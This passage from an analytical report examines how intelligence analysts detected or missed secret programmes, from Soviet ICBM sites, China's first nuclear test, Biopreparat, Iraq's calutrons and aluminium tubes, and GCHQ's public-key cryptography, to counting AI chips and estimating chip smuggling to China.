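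Yur'ya had four launch areas, each with two long pads 1,000 feet apart, compared with 1,300 feet at Tyuratam. At both places a railway ended at long sidings where crews could transfer missiles to road vehicles, and a large building stood near the pads, probably for preparing missiles. At Yur'ya the roads had unusually wide curves, and three anti-aircraft missile sites stood about 17 miles from the centre. The pads pointed slightly west of north. On the shortest route round the globe, that heading leads over the Arctic to the American Great Plains.

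A site unrelated to missiles was very unlikely to share its whole layout with a missile range in Kazakhstan, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a missile site was very high. The individual features were weaker evidence, because a fenced clearing in a forest could have many purposes, and loggers and farmers used other roads in the area.

The photographs also gave a rough idea of the size of the base. Twenty barracks buildings each measured about 120 by 35 feet, or 84,000 square feet in all. If each man had 150 square feet, the barracks could house 560 men. However, cloud covered parts of the complex, and glare around bright objects in the dark forest blurred the outlines of the pads. The analysts could not find the store for nuclear warheads.

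Three of the four launch areas at Yur'ya looked complete, but the site was for a second-generation missile that was still in flight tests at Tyuratam. Analysts did not expect the missile to be ready until the second half of 1962. They could judge from the photographs how far construction had progressed, but they needed evidence from the test range to judge whether the missile worked.

Comparing sites with the test range remained the standard method. By October 1962 the CIA (1962) had sorted ICBM sites into three types: single pads served by rail, pairs of pads served by road, and a new type that probably had underground silos. The first two had known counterparts at Tyuratam. The first type was built for the SS-6, and analysts had seen operational examples only at Plesetsk, which the 1960 review had listed only as a possible site.

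### How broad coverage made it possible to infer absence

In June 1961 the agencies still put the current Soviet force at 50 to 100 ICBMs, according to Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network. In September the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, citing new information from the test range and from likely deployment areas. Analysts had identified five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places they had not suspected, and had found that many of the suspected places contained no ICBMs.

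By then the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. Even this partial coverage was good evidence against a large force, because a large force would need many bases and the chance of missing nearly all of them was small.

If every complex had eight launchers, like Yur'ya, a force of 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If each complex also had an even chance of being in the photographed half, analysts would expect to find about 12. The September estimate named only one, Plesetsk, as perhaps operational. The chance of finding no more than one of the 25 would be less than one in a million. Bases are not scattered at random, so that figure is too low, but a force of 200 had still become very hard to believe.

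Fifty launchers would need only about six complexes, and the chance of finding no more than one of them would be about one in nine. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers in September, and the photographs alone ruled that out less firmly than they ruled out 200. The CIA's upper figure of 25 also allowed for a few undiscovered operational complexes.

Failing to find something is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. The analysts could check this because they were also looking for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In the western Soviet Union they firmly identified about 50 sites with some 200 launch pads, most of them in woodland. They kept their estimate of 250 to 300 medium-range launchers and became more confident of it. A search that found so many medium-range sites would probably also have found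 the bigger ICBM complexes if there had been many of them.

The analysts also had a report from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, who said in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few ICBMs ready. A spy could be mistaken or planted, but the photographs were independent evidence.

Building a complex took about two years, so analysts could also use the photographs to forecast the number of launchers. For mid-1963, they calculated a low figure of 74 by assuming 10 existing launchers and eight new complexes with eight launchers each. They calculated a high figure of 121 by assuming 25 existing launchers and 12 new complexes. They rounded the range to 75 to 125. The actual number was 91, while the Air Force had predicted about 250.

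### A tower at Lop Nur

The United States knew less about China's nuclear programme than about the Soviet one. The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) says the evidence clearly proved that China had nuclear and missile programmes but was not enough to reconstruct them as analysts had done for Soviet ones.

In April 1964 photographs showed a 325-foot tower near Lop Nur, in the desert of western China. By early August workers had marked out about 60 per cent of a circle around it, 19,600 feet across, and were building bunkers and places for instruments. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, reported that the intelligence agencies were now convinced the site was for nuclear tests and thought it could be ready in about two months. China exploded its first bomb there on 16 October, ten weeks after the August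 photographs.

Yet the same estimate put the first test "sometime after the end of 1964", although it did not rule out an earlier one. The analysts admitted that it was odd to prepare a test site without having a bomb nearly ready. They suggested that different parts of the programme were advancing at different speeds, and that the Chinese might have started on the site early because Lop Nur was so remote. These explanations were reasonable, but test sites with instruments are much more common shortly before a test than years before one, so the tower should have shifted the odds considerably towards an early date.

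Some officials gave this evidence more weight. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, expected an early test. John McCone, the CIA's director, later said he had told European leaders in mid-September to expect one within 30 to 60 days. On 29 September Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, announced that China might soon explode a bomb.

### The wrong source of fuel

The August estimate was wrong about the date because the analysts thought China's bomb fuel would come from what they believed was a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) sets out their timetable. The reactor could not have started before early 1962. Irradiating the fuel would take a year, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and making a bomb would take another 9 to 12 months. The earliest possible test was therefore in early 1964,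 and ordinary difficulties would delay it until late 1964 or 1965.

The test took place in October 1964, within that range. But photographs from March 1964 suggested that workers had only recently finished the reactor site. The analysts now thought the reactor had started in late 1963 at the earliest. They allowed at least 18 months from then to a bomb, so they moved their earliest date to mid-1965. This replaced a roughly correct forecast with a wrong one, and the analysts had assumed the wrong fuel in both.

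The analysts considered that China might have another reactor, but thought a second operating source unlikely. They had photographed much of the land around nearly all the places with signs of atomic work, and about half of the places geographically suited to a reactor. Half coverage is weak evidence against one reactor, although it had been strong evidence against 25 missile complexes. If a hidden reactor is equally likely to be in either half, failing to find it in the photographed half only halves the odds that it exists.

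The uranium in fact came from a plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, that had been photographed repeatedly. Its gaseous diffusion building had looked largely complete from the outside in 1959. Photographs from the spring and early summer of 1963 showed one apparently finished power line, but only two of a probable 38 transformers. In their 1963 estimate, the analysts also judged that making weapon-grade uranium would take at least twice the floor area of the main building. They expected the Chinese to build an extension first, and put the earliest date for weapon-grade uranium at 1966, with 1968 or 1969 more likely.

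After the explosion, Hughes acknowledged in *The Chinese Test* that the existing building had looked complete and ready to run by September 1963. Analysts still judged that it was not operating. In August 1964 they called the plant "incomplete", presumably because they were waiting for the second building.

The photographs had shown the plant's position and dimensions well enough, but it was hard to infer enrichment from floor area because enrichment depended on how many separation stages fitted into the building and how the operators used them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) later suggested that the Chinese could have worked in batches, passing partly enriched uranium through the same equipment again. With perfect barriers, half the stages needed for 90 per cent enrichment would raise natural uranium to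 about 20 per cent, and a second pass could raise it to 90. This would take longer but would not require extending the building, so an aerial photograph would not show whether the operators ran the uranium through once or twice.

### Uranium in the debris

According to the Air Force Technical Applications Center, seven acoustic stations and 11 of 13 electromagnetic pulse stations detected the test, and their data indicated a yield of about 19 kilotons. Aircraft collected the best debris samples near Japan the next day, at about 30,000 feet. The White House's *Statement by the President on Chinese Communist Detonation of Nuclear Devices* (1964) called the explosion no surprise.

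The bomb's use of uranium-235 was a surprise, however. In *Memorandum for the Record*, McCone (1964) describes telling President Johnson on 17 October that the Lanzhou plant was two to three years from operation. He suggested that Baotou and a second suspected reactor, near Yumen, could together have supplied enough plutonium. On 19 October Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told congressional leaders that the bomb had probably used plutonium. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) adds that debris evidence challenged this later that day. Analysis of the fission products, a method also used on the Soviet bomb in 1949, showed that the fuel was uranium-235.

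Analysts could not tell from the debris where the Chinese had enriched the uranium. Hughes considered Soviet supply hard to believe, and thought a second diffusion plant would need about 100 megawatts, which was difficult to reconcile with what analysts knew of the Chinese power grid. An electromagnetic plant, which separates isotopes with magnets, might have escaped notice. Explanations that relied on Lanzhou alone seemed to him "only just feasible".

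In February 1965 the agencies still thought the bomb's uranium had most likely been partly enriched at Lanzhou and then enriched further by an electromagnetic process, though nobody had found a plant for the second step (CIA, *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, 1965). Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, cites later historical work showing that the Lanzhou plant had produced the bomb's uranium and had begun making weapon-grade material by late 1963.

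## Programmes that were missed and one that did not exist

American analysts were wrong about the fuel for China's first bomb, but they knew that China was trying to build one. Observers made a larger mistake about the Soviet biological weapons programme by greatly underestimating its size. Before 1991 they missed Iraq's main method of enriching uranium, and in 2002 they inferred an Iraqi nuclear programme that did not exist. Outsiders also did not know that British government mathematicians had invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet communication, several years before anyone published it.

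### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or transferring biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. During the 1970s the Soviet government nevertheless built up Biopreparat, a network of civilian institutes and factories that secretly worked on these weapons. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation lists four main research institutes, a small directorate of the General Staff that ran the military side, and a commission that oversaw the whole programme.

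Biopreparat had dual-use cover, meaning it hid behind legitimate work that needed the same equipment, buildings and staff. Vaccine researchers also grow dangerous microbes in sealed laboratories, and vaccine factories own large fermenters and freeze-dryers. Microbes multiply from a tiny sample, so a biological weapons programme does not need tons of scarce material the way a nuclear programme needs uranium. Orders for fermenters and satellite photographs of the factories that used them were therefore weak evidence of a weapons programme.

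The best clue was an anthrax epidemic that killed at least 66 people in April and May 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a military microbiology laboratory called Compound 19. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military did not tell even local health officials what had happened, and the news leaked abroad that autumn. American agencies believed the laboratory had released anthrax spores into the air, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat.

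The Soviet explanation had some support. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) confirms that anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917 and that animals south of the city died of it that spring. Officials had also seized and burned uninspected meat at checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet physicians visited the United States and described 79 intestinal cases and 17 skin infections. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and three of his later co-authors heard them and thought the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence.

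The dead animals did little to support the meat story, because a cloud of spores would also have killed livestock downwind. The order of events was more informative, because if infected meat were the source, the animals would have fallen ill before the people. The first recorded human case began on 4 April, while the earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April. But outsiders did not have these records in the 1980s, and the KGB had confiscated the hospital files.

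In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's four main institutes, defected while at a scientific conference abroad. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The Guardian (2001) reports that his team had made an airborne form of plague that could survive outside the laboratory, and that his institute had worked on cruise missiles to spread germs. Pasechnik told interviewers that for a long time he had not known the work broke the 1972 treaty. If a director could be unaware of the violation, outsiders had little chance of learning about it from the institute's purchases.

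A second defector, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and had earlier run one of its largest production plants. But the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the Ministry of Defence ran a larger and more important part of the programme, and that the open literature contains almost nothing about it. The defectors came from the civilian side and could not give a full account of the military one.

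The evidence about Sverdlovsk also improved after the Soviet Union collapsed. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) summarised autopsies showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and his colleagues visited the city in 1992 and 1993 to find out where the victims had been. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the government had compiled to compensate families, interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of them, and read names and dates on gravestones.

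They then mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations fell within a narrow strip running about four kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five victims who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes that began beside the laboratory on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but in fewer than 2 per cent of observations during the rest of the month.

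It is hard to see how infected meat could have produced this pattern. The researchers got the wind records from an archive in Colorado, so the missing evidence had been the victims' addresses and movements, which they could not collect without access to the city.

The map still showed very little about the size of the Soviet programme. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, and they did not know what work had caused the release. Officials at the laboratory said they had been developing a vaccine. Anyone who had interpreted the epidemic correctly in 1979 would have learned of work with anthrax at one military site, but not of the weapons research in civilian institutes.

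### Iraq's outdated method of enriching uranium

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In November 1990 American agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. That judgement appears in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman.

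After the Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Davis and Kay (1992), who both took part in the discovery, describe it in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. They estimated that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Its most advanced method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic isotope separation, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then largely abandoned.

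A calutron, the machine used for this process, gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a strong magnetic field. The field bends their paths, and the lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a slightly tighter curve. For atoms with the same charge and energy, the radius is proportional to the square root of the mass, so the two radii differ by a factor of the square root of 238/235, or 1.0064. At a radius of one metre, the two kinds of atom land about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle, and separate pockets collect them. Each calutron handles very little uranium at a time, so a bomb programme needs dozens of machines and a great deal of electricity.

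American analysts had discounted calutrons because they had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Most experts expected Iraq to use gas centrifuges. Iraq was working on those too, which may have made the calutrons easier to overlook.

Calutrons made more sense for Iraq than for a country that could buy whatever it wanted. Iraq had cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that stood idle much of the time. American design data from the 1940s was public. No export controls covered the materials, machine tools, vacuum parts and electronics, because ordinary laboratories used them too. Computer controls could also keep the machines running more of the time than in the 1940s. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying the equipment might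 attract attention, so they chose an old method partly to hide the programme.

Iraq also disguised the most distinctive parts. Its state electricity company ordered huge iron cores from Europe in rough form, with specifications chosen to avoid suspicion, and Iraqi factories machined them into magnet parts. A finished magnet with its coil was about 5.5 metres across and weighed more than 50 tons. Davis and Kay leave open whether the quantities Iraq bought should have alerted intelligence agencies.

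The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It lacked the multiple fences and air defences that might have marked it as important, because the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone. During the war, analysts thought it might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. This convinced the Americans that the site mattered, and they destroyed it in a large air raid.

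The first UN team arrived in May 1991 and ruled out both centrifuges and missiles. Two buildings beside the main hall contained about 130 one-megawatt transformers, fed by a 175-megawatt substation on the site. A centrifuge plant with Tarmiya's planned output would have needed well under one megawatt to run its machines. During the same visit, an electrical engineer fled Iraq and said he had worked on a huge electromagnetic separation project, which explained the power supply.

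Observers had meanwhile noticed Iraqi crews burying, digging up and moving large metal discs. Inspectors tried to examine equipment at a military base on 23 June, but Iraqi officials kept them out for three days and then showed them an empty compound. On 28 June the inspectors arrived unannounced at another base, west of Baghdad. Some of them saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back as they watched from a water tower. Others drove round and photographed the convoy. Iraqi security men fired at them and searched them, but the inspectors kept their film.

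Under UN pressure, Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes. Tarmiya had eight separators running and 17 under assembly, out of a planned 70. If all 70 had worked as designed, they could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. By Iraq's account, the plant had produced only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4 per cent. In September inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that proved Iraq was also designing a bomb. Iraqi forces then held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

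In *Iraq's calutrons* (2001), the physicist Gsponer disputes that the method was unforeseeable. He recalls concluding in 1979 that Iraq had chosen it. But Davis and Kay date Iraq's first experiments to 1982, so at most he had found early interest in the technique.

Transformers and magnet parts are much more common at a calutron plant than at a centrifuge plant, which gives them a high likelihood ratio. They help only an analyst who already considers calutrons possible, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

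### The aluminium tubes

The discovery of Iraq's calutrons made American analysts wary of underestimating Iraq again. UN inspections ended in 1998, and by the end of 2000 US intelligence agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. They obtained samples when a shipment bound for Iraq was seized abroad.

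The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, the cylinders that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) agreed. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for the bodies of Iraq's 81-millimetre artillery rockets. The State Department and the IAEA shared its view. The WMD Commission reviewed the technical arguments:

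| Feature | Argument for centrifuge rotors | Argument for rocket bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Strong enough to spin at high speed | Rocket makers in 14 countries used it, and Iraq had declared its own use in 1996 |
| Dimensions | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Exactly the same as Iraq's existing rocket, including the wall thickness |
| Tolerances | Apparently too strict for rockets | Looser than for Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |
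| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, even without the strict tolerances |

The tubes could have worked in centrifuges, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested them for the CIA and found that their small diameter made them a poor choice. Iraq's best earlier prototype could do four to five times as much separation as a machine with these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 machines, more than any country with a clandestine programme had ever operated.

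The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was old and inefficient. This was a reasonable argument after 1991, when experts had wrongly assumed that Iraq would not use calutrons because they were old and inefficient. But the Department of Energy pointed out that one of the two old designs, the Beams centrifuge, had never worked beyond a pilot plant. A CIA contractor successfully spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions a minute. Tests at higher speeds in January 2003 gave disputed results, and neither side changed its mind.

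All the agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges, and many CIA and DIA analysts treated this as evidence that it intended to. Suitability for centrifuges affects only one term of the likelihood ratio. The other term is how likely Iraq would be to seek such tubes if it wanted them for rockets, which the analysts badly underestimated.

They did so partly because they relied on the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons. The center judged the tubes "highly unlikely" to be for rockets, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, even though the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

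A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the matching dimensions should have counted. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 3 to 1 that an Iraqi tube order is for centrifuges rather than rockets. Tubes ordered for rockets would almost certainly match the existing rocket. Tubes ordered for centrifuges would match it only by coincidence or as a disguise, and one chance in ten is a generous estimate of that. The match is then ten times as likely if the tubes are for rockets, so the odds fall to 3 to 10, or a 23 per cent probability that they are for centrifuges. The official estimate of October 2002 instead called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its programme.

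The analysts also misread Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets, which both the CIA and the Army's experts called a cover story. Iraq would have given this explanation whether or not it was true, so the statement had a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the analysts treated it as evidence of deception and hence of a nuclear programme. The WMD Commission observed that, with this reasoning, nothing could have disproved their theory.

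Voting made the case look stronger. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), roughly ten agencies had one vote each on the October estimate. The CIA's majority included the National Security Agency, which mainly intercepts communications. Votes like this one added no evidence about the metal. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* argues that the Department of Energy's analysts were right but that the process effectively shut them out.

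The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. It cited attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of nuclear staff, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. The Niger reports came from forged documents, one of which referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The WMD Commission found the rest of the evidence too thin to support the conclusion. A department analyst told the commission that before the war the department had not wanted to deny that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

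Three official inquiries later examined the mistake. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available at the time pointed to rockets. Lord Butler's British inquiry, the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), found that British analysts had described the tubes' purpose carefully. It also noted that Iraq would have had to shorten the tubes and machine metal off the inside and outside before using them in centrifuges, which was odd if it had paid for such exact dimensions. The WMD Commission blamed poor analysis and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts.

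The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq's centrifuge work had essentially ended in 1991 and that rockets best explained the tubes. But it also found that shortly before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories, so its rockets may not have needed such precise ones. The group attributed the strict specifications largely to engineers who feared their superiors and wanted to look as if they were fixing the rockets' poor accuracy.

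Inspections had already provided better evidence before the war. A former IAEA inspector writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors proved to be a fatal mistake* that by early 2003 the agency was highly confident Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort. Inspectors could visit factories and question engineers, so they had a good chance of finding a programme with thousands of centrifuges. Their failure to find one should have made its existence seem considerably less likely.

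### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had a secret that needed no factory. In the 1960s the British armed forces struggled to distribute the vast number of secret keys they used to encrypt messages. Cryptographers assumed that the sender and the recipient had to share a secret beforehand. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, began to doubt this after reading a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line to drown out the speech for eavesdroppers, then subtract the noise at their own end. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he thought of the equivalent for written messages in bed one night and proved within minutes that it was possible in theory. He wrote up the proof in January 1970 but could not find a practical method.

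Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined GCHQ in 1973 and found a method of non-secret encryption within six weeks. He told Chalkdust, in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, that a colleague described the problem one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution that night. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the method in a few short paragraphs. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, *N*. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power *N*, divides by *N*, and sends the remainder. Anyone can do this, but reversing it is easy only for someone who knows the two primes, and finding them from *N* is impractical if they are large enough.

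With the primes 5 and 7, for example, *N* is 35. If the message is 2, the sender calculates 2³⁵, divides by 35, and sends the remainder, 18. The recipient uses the primes to calculate the decoding exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18³ by 5. The message is 2, because it is the only number below 35 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, found other methods at GCHQ, including one that lets two people create a shared key over an open line. Academics then reinvented the main ideas independently:

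| Idea | Written up at GCHQ | Published openly |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Creating a shared key over an open line | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

The discoveries left outsiders almost nothing to observe. GCHQ bought no special equipment and put up no buildings for them, and it already employed mathematicians. Flerov had noticed in 1942 that physicists had stopped publishing on fission, but nobody had yet published on public-key cryptography, so there was no similar gap in the journals.

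GCHQ's behaviour gave no clue either, because GCHQ did not use Cocks's method. It shared the method with allies but decided that the necessary computers would be too slow and expensive. If it had adopted the method widely, a foreign spy might have noticed British forces delivering fewer keys.

GCHQ therefore had a lead in ideas but got little practical advantage from it. Schneier reports in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts accept GCHQ's account, but that its mathematicians had not foreseen some important uses, such as digital signatures. The technique became important only through the work of academic researchers and the growth of the internet.

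Rumours circulated among academics for years, and some asked Cocks about them. GCHQ disclosed the work in 1997, when he was about to give a public talk and expected questions. Historians know of this missed programme only because GCHQ chose to reveal it. Other secret discoveries may never have come out, so nobody can calculate how common they are. AI methods that a few researchers find with little compute would also be hard to count if they were kept secret.

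### Why the observers were wrong

| Case | Main cause of the error | Effect | How the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Dual-use cover | Weapons work looked like medical research | Defectors |
| Iraq before 1991 | Wrong model of the method | Analysts ignored the right explanation | A defector and inspections |
| Iraq in 2002 | Motivated reading | Weak evidence looked strong | Inspections before and after the invasion |
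| GCHQ | No physical footprint | Outsiders had almost no evidence | Official disclosure |

More photographs or customs records would have done little to expose Biopreparat, because its sites and purchases had an innocent explanation. Intelligence agencies needed someone who knew what the scientists were doing. Iraq's calutrons were easier to detect from outside, since they needed huge magnets and a lot of power, but analysts had to consider the method before they could look for it. Even an analyst who had the right idea about GCHQ's work would have needed a document or a talkative employee to confirm it.

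The tubes were a different kind of problem because the United States already had the important evidence. Analysts could have compared the tubes with Iraq's known rocket before deciding what they were for. They leaned towards centrifuges because they feared missing a second Iraqi programme. That fear was understandable, and it could justify more inspections or preparations in case the programme was real, but it did not make the tubes better evidence of one.

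The experience of 1991 gave analysts good reason to start with higher odds of a hidden Iraqi programme in 2002. They should have counted that experience only once, in those odds, but they counted it again when they dismissed the rocket explanation as deception, and again when they took the lack of other evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its work well.

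## Counting AI chips

Training leading AI models in secret would probably require hundreds of thousands of AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Analysts can therefore try to add up what all the important suppliers sell and subtract what known buyers own to see how much is left for anyone else. The calcium orders at Bitterfeld, by contrast, covered only one supplier to the Soviet uranium programme.

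### A supply chain with few suppliers

A leading AI chip combines a processor with stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI estimates that just four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025.

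A secret buyer would therefore struggle to find a secret supplier. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for leading AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. China is the most important exception to this dependence on a few foreign firms, since Huawei designs AI chips that Chinese factories can make. But an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI compute Huawei will produce in 2026 at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. The Chinese government could probably hide Chinese-made chips more easily than imported ones, but it has far fewer of them.

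### What remains after the known owners

The calculation is a subtraction:

unexplained remainder = chips produced − chips traced to known owners

For production, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies mainly on the designers' reported revenue, chip prices and analysts' estimates. Most of its figures could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because the company has disclosed some of its shipments, and the Amazon figures are the least. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the chips among buyers, using company disclosures and press reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten quote the result, which describes the world's stock at roughly the end of 2025:

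| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies that Epoch AI names | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these units "chips", but they are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes a correction of about one million H100-equivalents as around 5 per cent of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The difference between the number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents is largest for China. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with American export rules, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million of them. They amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk also points out a weakness of the unit, since the H20's fast memory arguably makes it better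 than an H100 for inference.

The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a 24 November 2026 update to its sales data and reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to a tenth of the total in the table.

The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Others" belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace much of this group and of the Chinese total, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

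This limit is high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The count therefore made a secret project much larger than the open ones unlikely, but it did not rule out one using nearly as many chips as Anthropic.

The remainder is also very sensitive to errors, as it was in the CIA's regional estimates of Soviet electricity. A 5 per cent error in the total is a million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire unaccounted amount. Until April 2026, Epoch AI overstated "Others" by about that much because it failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly. An analyst could have mistaken the excess for a secret stockpile.

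Delays between sale and use add to the uncertainty. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take months to reach a data centre and start working. Because sales are growing so quickly, a considerable share of the chips sold so far is always not yet in use.

### How many chips smugglers took to China

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. If China legally bought or produced another 1.12 million, smuggled chips made up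 about a fifth of its compute at the low end of the range and nearly three-fifths at the high end.

A smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimates the flow of smuggled chips at both points, which it calls diversion and resale.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations. The alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. The suspicion about the other 50,000 comes from the same kind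 of subtraction as the worldwide count.

Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the Supermicro hardware, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then subtracts about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reporting.

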